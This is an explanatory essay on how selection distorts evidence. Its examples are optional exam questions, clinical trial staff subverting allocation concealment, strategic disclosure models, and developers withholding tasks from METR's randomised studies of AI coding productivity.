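| GCSE English literature | 13% | 10% | 0.4 of a grade at grade 7, 0.5 at grade 4 |
| GCSE history | 23% | 35% | about 1 grade at grade 7, 0.75 at grade 4 |
| A level sociology | 6% | 8% | about 0.17 of a grade at A, nearly 0.25 at C |

The history gaps are between options in different papers, and the choice of option usually reflects what a school decided to teach, so the gaps may include differences in teaching as well as in the questions. Exam boards can set separate grade boundaries for separate papers, but the last column shows that this didn't remove the differences. Examiners also couldn't have reused one year's correction the next year, because only a small proportion of the optional questions kept the same relative difficulty.

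Adding a fixed number of marks to scores on the harder option may not make up for the difference in difficulty, even within one year. *Assessing comparability of optional questions* (Harrison, 2018) examined a paper from the English exam board AQA and found that the gap in difficulty between two sets of questions was much wider for weak candidates than for very strong ones. Any single correction would give some candidates too many marks and others too few.

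In Oregon's state assessment, students chose one of two extended problems to solve. In *Problem Choice by Test Takers*, Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998) found that one problem was more popular and that students' scores differed depending on which one they chose. The researchers thought that offering a choice might be justified, but that the scores would need equating before anyone used them for high-stakes decisions.

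### Choosing first and answering everything

An experimenter can obtain the missing answers by asking candidates which question they prefer and then having them answer every question. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) did this with multiple-choice questions in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*. Patterson describes the version they published in 1995, in which students answered 20 AP chemistry questions and stated a preference within three pairs. An earlier exam without choice had shown that question 12 was much harder than question 11, yet the students who preferred question 12 did better on question 11.

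Results were less discouraging for essays, where choice is more common. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, tested AP history students. Each student saw two of four topics, picked the one they felt better prepared for, and then wrote on both. Scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic. Even so, 32% of students in US history and 29% in European history did better on the topic they had rejected. Depending on which topic students preferred, between 61% and 92% had made the best choice.

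The preferred essay also measured knowledge of history better. In US history, its correlation with an outside measure was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for the other essay. In European history, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.44. This fits the idea that choice can make a test more informative, but the best-of-k model with normal noise doesn't predict the gap. In that model, the better and worse of two scores are mirror images, so they correlate equally well with ability. Something else must have made the rejected essay less informative. Perhaps students put less effort into it, or strong and weak students alike scored poorly on topics they hadn't studied.

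Allen, Holland and Thayer (2005), in *Measuring the Benefits of Examinee-Selected Questions*, used the same essays to test whether an analyst can ignore how students chose. Patterson reports that in five of eight samples, students who preferred a topic scored significantly higher on it than those who didn't, while the other three showed no significant relationship. So the simple assumption behind equating was in doubt in most of the samples.

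Liu and Wang, in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items* (2015), repeated the design with 513 pupils aged about 14 and seven pairs of multiple-choice maths questions. They then hid each pupil's answers to the questions they had not preferred and tried to recover the full-data results. Models that included a tendency to choose in certain ways came closer to those results than standard models did, and this tendency was positively correlated with mathematical ability. This suggests that analysts can partly correct for choice, but Liu and Wang could tell which model came closer only because they had the full data, which an ordinary exam doesn't provide.

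### Mistaken choices and unprepared topics

The essay experiment gives a rough idea of how much the benefits of choice shrink when candidates make mistakes. Suppose they choose between two equally hard questions on the basis of a forecast, and the noise in the forecast has a correlation of r with the noise in the score. If both are normal, they pick the better question with this probability:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

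Choosing correctly 70% of the time corresponds to an r of about 0.59. In the running example, this gives a false-negative rate of about 32% when false positives are held at 5%, compared with 23% for a perfect choice and 36% for an assigned question. The true rate for the history students may be even closer to 36%, because the roughly 70% who didn't make the wrong choice include those who scored the same on both essays.

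Choosing the wrong question does more harm when the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose one of two questions lowers every candidate's score by 1, and the examiner uses the same cutoff for both. If candidates always choose the question on which they will score higher, the false-negative rate is 28%, still lower than with one question of known difficulty. The rate rises to 44% if they choose at random, with strong candidates failing 25% of the time when they pick the easier question and 63% when they pick the harder one.

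So unequal questions are not unfair in themselves if everyone sees the same list and can use all of it. Wang, Wainer and Thissen made a similar point in their 1995 article, which Patterson quotes. They wrote that if the choice counts as part of the test, "everyone has received the same form and no equating is necessary". But the test then also measures how well candidates choose questions.

Candidates may also be able to attempt fewer questions than the exam paper offers, and the examiner often doesn't know how many. Bramley and Crisp (2019), in *Spoilt for choice*, distinguish candidates who have prepared every topic from those who prepared only the topics they expected to appear, and from those whose teachers covered only some of the material. With the cutoff of 2.32 calculated earlier for the best of five, a strong candidate who can attempt all five questions fails 9.5% of the time, but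 one who can attempt only two fails 39% of the time.

### The choice as a measure of ability

*Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) found that an examiner could measure ability just from which questions candidates chose, without marking any answers, and that this measure might be as reliable as ordinary marking. If questions were interchangeable, as the model assumes, an examiner would learn nothing from these choices.

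This is possible when strong and weak candidates tend to choose different questions. If 60% of strong candidates and 30% of weak ones pick question A, picking A doubles the odds that a candidate is strong. In the running example, that is as much evidence as a score of 1.35. Several such choices could add up to strong evidence.

Choice patterns can be fairly stable. Xiang Bo Wang (1999) gave a short version of the AP chemistry exam to 618 students in Hawaii, and their choices almost exactly matched those of candidates across the country in 1989. Wang also notes that candidates often score lower on the more popular questions. Weaker candidates may prefer those questions, but markers may also play a part. Patterson cites a 1987 study by Gee, who thought markers became harsher after reading too many essays on the same topic.

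However, the link between ability and choice differs between exams. In a study by Fitzpatrick and Yen that Patterson summarises, pupils in grades 3 and 5 who chose the easiest tasks tended to have below-average scores. In most of the GCSE options that He and Black studied, abler pupils were more likely to choose the easier questions. An examiner would have to learn the pattern for each exam, and it might not hold once candidates knew that their choices counted, because a weak candidate can tick the question that strong candidates prefer much more easily than answer it. Thissen and Wainer suggested the method for surveys such as America's National Assessment of Educational Progress, where pupils have little to gain from gaming it. They recommended that pupils record their choices before they start work, so that the choices are useful even if the pupils don't answer the questions.

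### The dispute over fairness

The best argument for choice is that candidates have been taught different material. A history teacher has time to cover only some periods in depth. If the exam demands an essay on a period the class skipped, a student who argues well about history will get a low mark for a reason that has little to do with skill. Patterson cites an argument by Linn and colleagues that choice reduces this kind of error by letting students use what they were taught. Bridgeman and colleagues point out that when time is short, "someone must choose the essay topic", and an examiner's choice favours whoever happens to have studied that topic. Choice also lets teachers concentrate on what they teach best, and a longer list of questions can cover more of the syllabus. Some advocates expect candidates to try harder on questions that interest them.

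In November 1994, before the first Matura, Slovenia's national board recommended optional questions because it wasn't sure that all schools had taught the same curriculum. The board seems to have meant this to be temporary, but seven subjects still offered a choice in 2009. Cankar argues that the original reason no longer applied by then, because the exam itself had made the curriculum more uniform.

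The measured benefits of choice are modest. In *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking*, Powers and Bennett (1998) randomly gave different versions of an experimental test to people taking the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. According to Patterson, those who chose a question scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than those assigned to it, and scores on chosen questions were more closely related to the total score. Patterson also describes a writing test in Georgia in which choice made no significant difference to scores overall, although the gap between Black and white students was 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller with choice.

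Opponents reply that choice can hide gaps in what a candidate knows or can do. Patterson argues, for example, that a medical licensing body shouldn't let candidates choose between stitching a wound and drawing blood, because doctors have to do both. Choosing also takes time, and it may encourage candidates to rely on a few memorised answers, as the agrégation's jury complains.

Thissen and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that fair choice is possible only when it is unnecessary. Cankar explains that if the questions are truly equivalent, candidates will get the same result whichever they choose, and otherwise their marks are not comparable. But questions can be equally hard on average and still suit different people. One student may know more about the American Civil War and another about the civil rights movement. In the best-of-k model, choice helps because of such differences.

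Wainer and Thissen would object that a test on which these differences matter measures more than one kind of knowledge. They accept choice only when the options differ in ways that are "irrelevant to what is being tested". The best-of-k model treats knowledge of a particular topic as irrelevant in this sense.

In 2020, after the pandemic had left pupils in England with very uneven teaching, some people wanted more optional questions in the 2021 exams so that pupils could avoid material they hadn't covered. In December 2020, Ofqual's *Optionality* acknowledged the idea's appeal but warned that it could hurt the pupils it was meant to help. Exam boards would have to write the extra questions in a hurry, and some pupils might not find the ones they had been taught to answer. Questions within a paper share one set of grade boundaries, so the boards couldn't lower the boundaries just for pupils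 who ended up with a harder option.

Ofqual also warned that choice might widen the gap between rich and poor pupils, because able and less deprived pupils were more likely to choose easier options. Research by He and Black found this tendency in most of the GCSE options they examined, but only in raw marks. After accounting for grade boundaries, they found no clear relationship between pupils' backgrounds and how hard it was to get a given grade on the route they had taken. Their result therefore supports the warning mainly for choices within a single paper, which many of the proposals for 2021 involved. Ofqual suggested that telling teachers and pupils in advance what the exams would cover could help with lost teaching without these drawbacks.

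## A researcher who does not say how much was left out

A company testing its own drug wants it approved, so it may have a reason to choose patients who make the drug look good. In the trial model of Di Tillio and colleagues, a biased researcher gives the new treatment to the healthiest patients and uses the sickest as controls. When the noise is normally distributed, an evaluator who knows about this selection benefits from it, as an examiner does. But unlike an examiner, a regulator usually has to rely on the researcher to report the size of the pool.

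### Giving the new treatment to the healthier patients

Each patient in the model has two possible outcomes. Without the new treatment, the outcome is ε, the patient's underlying health. With it, the outcome is θ + ε, where the treatment effect θ is the same for everyone. The evaluator wants to know θ but sees only one outcome per patient. The researcher already knows every patient's ε.

In the running example, a useless treatment adds 0 to a patient's health and an effective one adds 2. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two patients gets the treatment. The control patient's result gives the evaluator no information, because the model assumes the evaluator already knows how health varies in the population. The trial is therefore equivalent to one random result, and an evaluator who limits false positives to 5% rejects 36% of effective treatments.

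Now suppose that the researcher treats the healthier patient and the evaluator knows this. Because that patient started ahead, an effective treatment must leave them at least 2 points ahead of the control patient, and any smaller gap proves that the treatment is useless. The evaluator can reject the treatment whenever the gap is below 2 points, and otherwise accept it when the treated patient scores above about 1.67. False positives stay at 5%, and false negatives fall to about 14%, compared with 23% without the control patient.

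An evaluator who believes that a coin toss made the selection would be badly misled. Readers of a trial normally estimate a treatment's effect from the difference between the two groups. With this selection, a useless treatment seems to add 1.13 points on average, more than half of what an effective treatment really adds.

### How trial staff get around randomisation

To prevent this, trial organisers draw up a random sequence of assignments and hide it from the staff who enrol patients, a precaution called *allocation concealment*. A British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, kept the assignments in numbered, sealed envelopes.

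Staff have often found ways to read such sequences in advance. Between 1988 and 1995, Schulz asked more than 400 people at workshops on trial methods about this, and about half recalled or had witnessed a case. Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson (2016), in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, caution that these were informal recollections shared in front of other people. The recollections don't show what share of trials had the problem. Some staff held envelopes up to the light, opened them early, or enrolled two patients together and swapped their envelopes. Some guessed the next assignment. If every block of two patients contains one treated patient and one control, anyone who learns the first assignment knows the second.

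In *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial*, Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues (2017) described a hernia surgery trial with 654 patients in Britain and Ireland. The new operation was likely to need a longer general anaesthetic, so surgeons might have thought it less suitable for frail, older people. For the first half of the trial, clinicians used sealed envelopes to assign patients. Patients assigned to the new operation had a median age of 59, against 63 for the controls, and most of the difference came from three clinicians. One of them had a median age of 33 in the new-operation group and 69 in the control group. A plot of one surgeon's envelope numbers against the order of enrolment showed that envelopes 3, 11 and 16 had never been used. When clinicians had to telephone a central office for each assignment, the age differences became small enough to be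 due to chance. The organisers left the three clinicians' envelope-period patients out of the final analysis.

People often interfere with which patients get a treatment for reasons other than making it look good. *Planning a clinical research study* describes junior doctors who held envelopes up to a bright light to see which treatment came next, so that they wouldn't have to trouble their seniors with the more demanding one late at night. Others wanted the patients in greatest need to get the treatment they thought best. Giving a promising drug to the sickest patients makes it look worse than it is.

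This may help explain why estimates of the average bias have shrunk. In 1995, Schulz and others found that trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated treatment effects, measured as odds ratios, by 41%. According to Paludan-Müller and colleagues, a 2012 overview of seven such studies put the figure at 7%. A small average can result from large errors in opposite directions, and a reader of a single trial can't tell the direction of its error. Researchers also don't always report enough for readers to judge the risk. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites a study in which more than half of the Danish protocols examined did not adequately describe allocation concealment.

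### An evaluator who does not adjust

Suppose a researcher has k results, shows the highest, and lets the evaluator believe it is the only one. The evaluator keeps the cutoff at 1.645. As explained earlier, this is the right cutoff for a random result if weak and strong candidates are equally common and a false positive is about 3.6 times as bad as a false negative. The last column of the table gives the total harm from both errors for 100 weak and 100 strong candidates, using that weighting.

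| Results in the pool (k) | False positives | False negatives | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% | 54 |
| 2 | 10% | 13% | 48 |
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 57 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.6% | 83 |
| 20 | 64% | practically 0% | 233 |
| 100 | 99% | practically 0% | 361 |

If the evaluator knew that the result was the best of five and chose the cutoff accordingly, the total harm would be only 27, half of what it would be without selection. When the evaluator doesn't know, the same selection increases the harm by half. Rejecting every candidate without looking at any evidence would give a total of 100, so the uninformed evaluator would do better to ignore the test when the result is the best of seven or more.

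The evaluator gains slightly when the researcher picks the better of two results. A strict cutoff already keeps out most weak candidates but also rejects many strong ones, and a second attempt lets more of the strong ones pass. Di Tillio and colleagues note in the 2018 version of their paper that selection can help even an unsuspecting evaluator in this way, if the evaluator was strongly inclined to reject.

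If the evaluator would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting without evidence, the two effects cancel exactly. Di Tillio and colleagues prove this in the 2017 version for any symmetric noise. The best cutoff for a random result is then halfway between the weak and strong averages, and both error rates have the same value, p.

1. With the better of two results, a weak candidate fails only if both results fall below the cutoff, which has probability (1 − p)². False positives therefore rise from p to 1 − (1 − p)², an increase of p − p².
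2. A strong candidate also fails only if both results fall below the cutoff, which now has probability p². False negatives therefore fall from p to p², a decrease of p − p².

In the running example, the cutoff is 1 and p is 16%. False positives rise by about 13 percentage points to 29%, and false negatives fall by about the same amount to 2.5%. An evaluator who does not respond to the selection is no worse off, so one who knows about it can only benefit.

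The balance disappears as the pool grows. With three results and the same cutoff, false positives reach 40%, while false negatives can fall only from 2.5% to 0.4%. Normal noise has no upper limit, so in a large enough pool even the weakest candidate will almost certainly have one result above any fixed cutoff. The evaluator ends up accepting everyone, and a passing score no longer distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. Only an evaluator who knew the size of the pool could use the highest score itself to identify strong candidates almost perfectly.

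### Suspecting selection without knowing its extent

Most evaluators are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose an evaluator thinks a result is equally likely to be a random one or the best of five. Holding false positives to 5% on average then requires a cutoff of about 2.12, which gives 30% false negatives. If the researcher revealed which it was each time, false negatives would average 23%. The uncertainty therefore increases false negatives, but the evaluator is still better off than with a result that is certainly random, which gives 36%. Di Tillio and colleagues make this point in general terms.

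Greater uncertainty about the pool's size can reverse that conclusion. If the pool is equally likely to hold one result or 100, a single cutoff that keeps false positives at 5% rejects 43% of strong candidates. Fewer would be rejected using a random result, and almost none using the best of a known 100. The single cutoff performs badly because a score of 3 is impressive for a single result but unremarkable for the best of 100.

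Suspicion can also hurt honest researchers. If an evaluator assumes that every result is the best of five and sets the cutoff at 2.32, a researcher who ran one trial of an effective treatment and reported it will be turned down 63% of the time. In the model, the researcher has no credible way to prove that there were no other trials.

### Dropping every result below a threshold

A researcher may discard every result that falls below some standard, instead of showing the best one. This is called *truncation*. In the earlier example, deleting every result below 1 and giving the evaluator one of the rest raised false negatives from 36% to 60%, even though the evaluator knew the rule. Deleting everything below 2 raises them to 71%.

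With exponential noise, deleting every result below 2 removes all the information about whether a candidate is weak or strong. Weak candidates' results above 2 have exactly the same distribution as strong candidates' results, because the chance that exponential noise goes a further unit is the same however far it has already gone.

Goel and DeGroot proved in 1992 that truncation does harm under certain conditions. Theorem 4 of the 2021 paper extends this to more distributions and more kinds of decision. When noise adds to ability, deleting more low results always makes a test less informative if the noise's hazard rate is logconcave. Deleting more high results always does the same if the reverse hazard rate is logconcave. Normal and logistic noise meet both conditions. Di Tillio and colleagues add that the harm remains with several independent results, even if the researcher uses a different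 threshold for each.

Knowing how many results were deleted restores some of the information that truncation removes. Suppose a researcher runs five trials and deletes every result below 1. Each result has an 84% chance of surviving if the candidate is strong and a 16% chance if the candidate is weak. An evaluator who knew there had been five trials could accept the candidate whenever at least three results survived. This rule has false positive and false negative rates of only 3% each, without using the scores. If the researcher doesn't say how many trials there were, the evaluator can't tell whether three surviving results came from three trials or twenty.

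### Why silence does not always give the researcher away

Economists have a well-known argument that researchers can't gain by hiding results. Di Tillio and colleagues trace it to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. Suppose a treatment's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. A researcher has a trial that measures it exactly, and can hide the result but can't falsify it.

1. If the evaluator took silence to mean average quality, 50, every researcher with a result above 50 would publish it.
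2. Silence would then come only from researchers with results below 50, so a sensible evaluator would take it to mean 25.
3. Researchers with results between 25 and 50 would now publish too, and silence would mean 12.5.

The process continues until only a researcher with a result of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. This process, called *unravelling*, happens without any law or rule about disclosure, as long as the evaluator assumes the worst about anything missing.

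This works only if the evaluator knows that something is missing. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) cites earlier work on evaluators who are unsure what the other side knows, including a 1985 paper by Dye. If only half of all researchers have a trial result, one who reports nothing may have nothing to report. The process then stops at the result where a researcher does equally well by publishing it or by staying silent and being taken for someone who may not have one. In this example that result is 41, and researchers withhold anything lower. If 90% of researchers have a result, they withhold those below 24, and even if 99% have one, they withhold those below 9.

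The same problem arises when a researcher has many results. If the evaluator knows there were eight trials and sees five, they can assume the other three went badly. If they don't know how many trials there were, five good results selected from twenty look like a complete set of five. A limit on how many results the researcher may submit also prevents this inference, because the researcher may have left results out only to stay within the limit.

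Finally, evaluators have to be sceptical enough. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites recent evidence that people allow for selection, but not enough.

### A laboratory test

The laboratory experiment by Degan and colleagues used a game in which a researcher chooses where to run a trial. The treatment's effect can differ between two sites, and the evaluator cares about the average of the two. Site choice also mattered in real trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States. Allcott (2015) found that results from the first 10 sites greatly overstated the effect at the next 101. The trials covered millions of people, but a large sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of sites.

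Participants in Montreal played the game with two bins of 50 balls, without any mention of research. Each bin was equally likely to be all red or all blue. Each red ball added a point to a project's value, so the project was worth 0, 50 or 100 points. The "researcher" chose which bin both players would see. The "evaluator" then accepted the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned 100 points if the evaluator accepted and nothing otherwise.

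For the first 30 rounds, researchers chose blindly which bin to show. For the next 30, they learned the colour of one bin before choosing. Their best strategy was to show that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue. The eighteen people who played researchers followed this strategy 84% of the time, and a third of them followed it in every round.

If researchers always follow the strategy, a blue bin means that both bins are blue, so the project is worth 0. If they chose blindly, the project would be worth 25 on average after a blue bin. After a red bin, the average is 67 with the strategy and 75 with a blind choice. Evaluators with a fixed sum of 10 should therefore stop accepting after blue, and those with 70 should stop accepting after red. The table shows how often they accepted in these two cases. In one group the researchers were people, and in the other a computer always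 followed the strategy.

| Fixed sum and colour shown | Researcher | Accepted, blind choice | Accepted, informed choice | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, blue | Person | 60% | 43% | 100%, then 0% |
| 10, blue | Computer | 88% | 37% | 100%, then 0% |
| 70, red | Person | 51% | 46% | 100%, then 0% |
| 70, red | Computer | 65% | 46% | 100%, then 0% |

The changes were statistically significant only with the computer, which suggests that some evaluators were unsure what human researchers would do. Their uncertainty was reasonable, because human researchers departed from the strategy 16% of the time. As a result, a blue bin was actually worth about 12 points on average, so accepting it instead of keeping 10 was slightly profitable. A red bin was worth about 69, so accepting it instead of keeping 70 lost the evaluator about one point, or 13 Canadian cents. The evaluators' clearest mistakes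 were with the computer, where they accepted worthless projects 37% of the time.

These weak reactions kept the researchers' approval rate from falling when they could look first. In theory, it should have fallen from 100% to 75% when evaluators had 10 points, and from 50% to 0% when they had 70. Instead, after Degan and colleagues adjusted for luck in the colours, it stayed at about 76% with 10 points and rose from 29% to 34% with 70. With 40 points, theory predicted a rise, and the rate rose from 59% to 65%.

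Evaluators' average earnings rose from 46 to 48 points when they leaned towards approval (a fixed sum of 10) and from 54 to 57 when they were roughly neutral (40), but fell from 69.9 to 68.4 when they leaned against approval (70). In the last case they would have earned more by ignoring the bins and always keeping the 70 points. The blind rounds always came first, so practice may explain part of the differences.

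The loss for demanding evaluators is consistent with the 2021 result that selection helps every evaluator when noise is normal, because the two models involve different kinds of selection. In the 2021 model, the treatment works equally well for everyone, and the researcher selects on health, which is noise. In the laboratory game, the researcher selects on the effect itself, so a good result at one site is less informative about the other. The game is based on the 2017 *Economic Journal* paper by Di Tillio and colleagues, in which a demanding evaluator loses from selection on the effect but gains from selection on noise.

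Di Tillio and colleagues attribute the demanding evaluator's loss to the upper limit on outcomes. A red bin is the best possible result, so selection makes it more common, but there is no better result that would point to two red bins. They note that in a similar model with smoother distributions, selecting on the effect generally helps the evaluator.

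## Programmers who choose which tasks enter an experiment

METR, a research organisation, ran two experiments on whether AI tools speed up programming. Developers chose which of their own tasks to submit, and in the second experiment many held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that this had made the second result unreliable.

### A coin toss for each task

For the first experiment, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) that they had contributed to for five years on average.

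1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work and reported how long it took.

Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can increase even when no more work gets done. Setting the list of tasks before the coin toss reduces this problem.

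To allow for differences in the length of tasks, the researchers fitted this equation:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The proportional change in time due to AI is then e^b − 1. Over 246 tasks, this came to 19%, meaning that AI slowed the developers down. The plain averages differed by 34%, but the coin tosses happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group (developers forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group). Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

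These developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models soon overtook. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
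|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but based this mainly on conversations with participants and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

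### Tasks held back before the toss

By late 2025, many developers had grown used to AI agents that write and test code by themselves. According to METR (2026), more of them refused to take part in its study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among participants who answered a survey, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because the coin toss might assign them to be done without AI. If that estimate was right, AI would have saved 90% of the time on each task.

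If programmers withhold some tasks, the experiment still gives a valid answer about the tasks they submit. Random assignment determines which of those tasks allow AI, so the two groups differ only by chance, and the confidence interval accounts for that. But the result applies only to the submitted tasks, while someone deciding whether to buy AI tools for a team of programmers wants to know about all their work.

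An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose developers submit 80% of their tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and withhold the other 20%, on which it would save 60%. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

The experiment will measure a saving of about 5% however many tasks the developers submit. The gap between that figure and the true saving is wider if the withheld tasks are also longer. If, without AI, each withheld task would take four times as long as a submitted one, the withheld tasks make up half of all the working time, and AI would save 32.5% of the total.

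METR can't make this correction with real numbers. The survey shows how many developers withheld tasks, but not how many tasks they withheld, and nobody timed those tasks. Even worst-case limits on the average would require knowing what share of tasks was withheld.

The first experiment also involved some selection. One developer told the researchers that the tasks were typical of the project's work but came "from the small end". Another later described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance.

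### Tasks abandoned after the toss

Some participants in the second experiment were less likely to finish submitted tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. One participant finished none of these. This can bias the result even for the submitted tasks, because the finished tasks in the two groups no longer differ only by chance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has no effect on how long tasks take. Each group has 100 tasks, of which 50 take one hour and 50 take five, so the average in each group is three hours. Developers finish every task in the AI group but give up on half of the five-hour tasks in the other group. The 75 finished tasks in that other group average 2.33 hours, so AI appears to make work take 29% longer. If developers had instead given up on half of the one-hour tasks, perhaps because they found them tedious, AI would have appeared to save 18%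 of the time.

Withholding the same tasks before the toss would have left the two groups alike, and the experiment would have correctly found no effect.

METR's equation partly protects against this because it compares tasks with similar forecasts. If the developers in the example had forecast the length of every task correctly, the equation would have removed the bias. But it can't adjust for trouble that developers discover only after they start.

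In the first experiment, Becker and colleagues found little sign of this problem. Developers had promised to finish every task whatever the coin toss decided. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and deliberately dropped another 24. The most common reason they gave for dropping a task was that it proved too hard, which accounted for 11 of the 24. Developers said these decisions had nothing to do with whether they could use AI, and the researchers agreed after reviewing the dropped tasks. Among developers who finished every assigned task, AI still increased the time taken, by 21%.

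In the second experiment, METR judged abandoned tasks a less severe problem than withheld ones. That may be right, but a few abandoned tasks can distort the result as much as a larger number of withheld ones, because abandoned tasks bias the comparison itself. Researchers can at least count abandoned tasks and look at the forecasts for them, whereas withheld tasks leave no record.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

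METR considers its second estimate "likely" to be a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers, because AI would probably have been more useful for the missing developers and tasks than for those in the experiment. It also thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

The argument depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. They withhold tasks based on how much time they expect AI to save. If those expectations were unrelated to the actual savings, the withheld tasks would resemble the submitted ones, and withholding them would not bias the result. In the first experiment, developers expected AI to help when it slowed them down, but they could still have been right about which tasks it suited best.

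An outside reanalysis of METR's public data estimated that AI saved 6% of the time over the whole second experiment. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, the saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the others. The forecasts therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, though the analyst didn't measure the uncertainty in these figures and deliberately made choices that favoured large savings. If the withheld tasks in the 80/20 example saved 12% instead of 60%, the average would be 6.4%. But the tasks developers refused to submit may well be more extreme than any they submitted.

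The same analyst then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed. This raised the estimated saving from 6% to about 20%. The data contain nothing about the missing half, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption.

Even if withholding tasks did lower the estimate, the true saving for the returning developers could be less than 18%. Their interval runs from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, so chance could have raised the estimate above the true saving on the submitted tasks, perhaps by more than withholding lowered it.

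Measurement problems could also have biased the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how much time the original task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than counting only the minutes they spent paying attention to the task. Some also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI.

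The time AI saves can also differ from the value it adds. In a later analysis of how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends a day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for code, so the same work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The engineer instead writes eight pieces of code and four documents in the day, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain measured on the new tasks is 50%. METR argues that the gain in value lies between the two figures, as long as people divide their time sensibly.

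Correcting for withheld tasks is complicated because some of them may be jobs that a developer would never have bothered with before AI made them quicker. Including them would increase the average time saving more than it increased the value of the work.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour in the first experiment to $50 in the second. It believes, based on interviews and surveys, that the extra selection came mainly from higher expectations of AI, though it accepts that lower pay probably contributed. Because both changed at once, METR can't tell from the results how much each mattered. Randomly assigning developers different pay rates would have helped to separate the two effects. The change from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time also doesn't reliably measure how much the tools improved, because six of the original 16 developers didn't return, and those who did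 may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

### Other ways to measure the effect

As one remedy, METR proposed a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, so that developers are more willing to accept the coin toss. Accepting it is likely to keep getting harder, because the more AI helps, the more extra time and effort it takes to do the same work without it.

Another option is to toss one coin per developer, who would then use AI for every task or for none. Developers would have no reason to hold back particular tasks, because the toss would apply to all of them. But more developers might refuse to join if they risked losing AI for the whole experiment. The results would also be less precise, because they would rest on comparing 57 people instead of 800 tasks, many of which shared a developer.

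Surveys avoid the need to take AI away from anyone. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. The first experiment is a reason to distrust such answers. The survey also had a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts.

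Records of AI use have the opposite bias to the second experiment, because they contain only tasks that people chose to give to AI. In an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on their overall gain. For example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall. The experiment's low estimate and the high one from the transcripts describe different people doing different work, so the true gain does not necessarily lie between them.

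Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to use the amount of code produced at the AI company Anthropic to estimate the gain in output. Staff there were adding eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and adjusting for this could lower the figure to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be of little use. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

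METR also suggested giving every developer the same task. Participants can't withhold a task that researchers choose, but it may not resemble real work. In their 2025 paper, Becker and colleagues had criticised an earlier experiment of this kind, in which programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. They thought the task was unrepresentative of most software development and similar to much of what AI models see in training.

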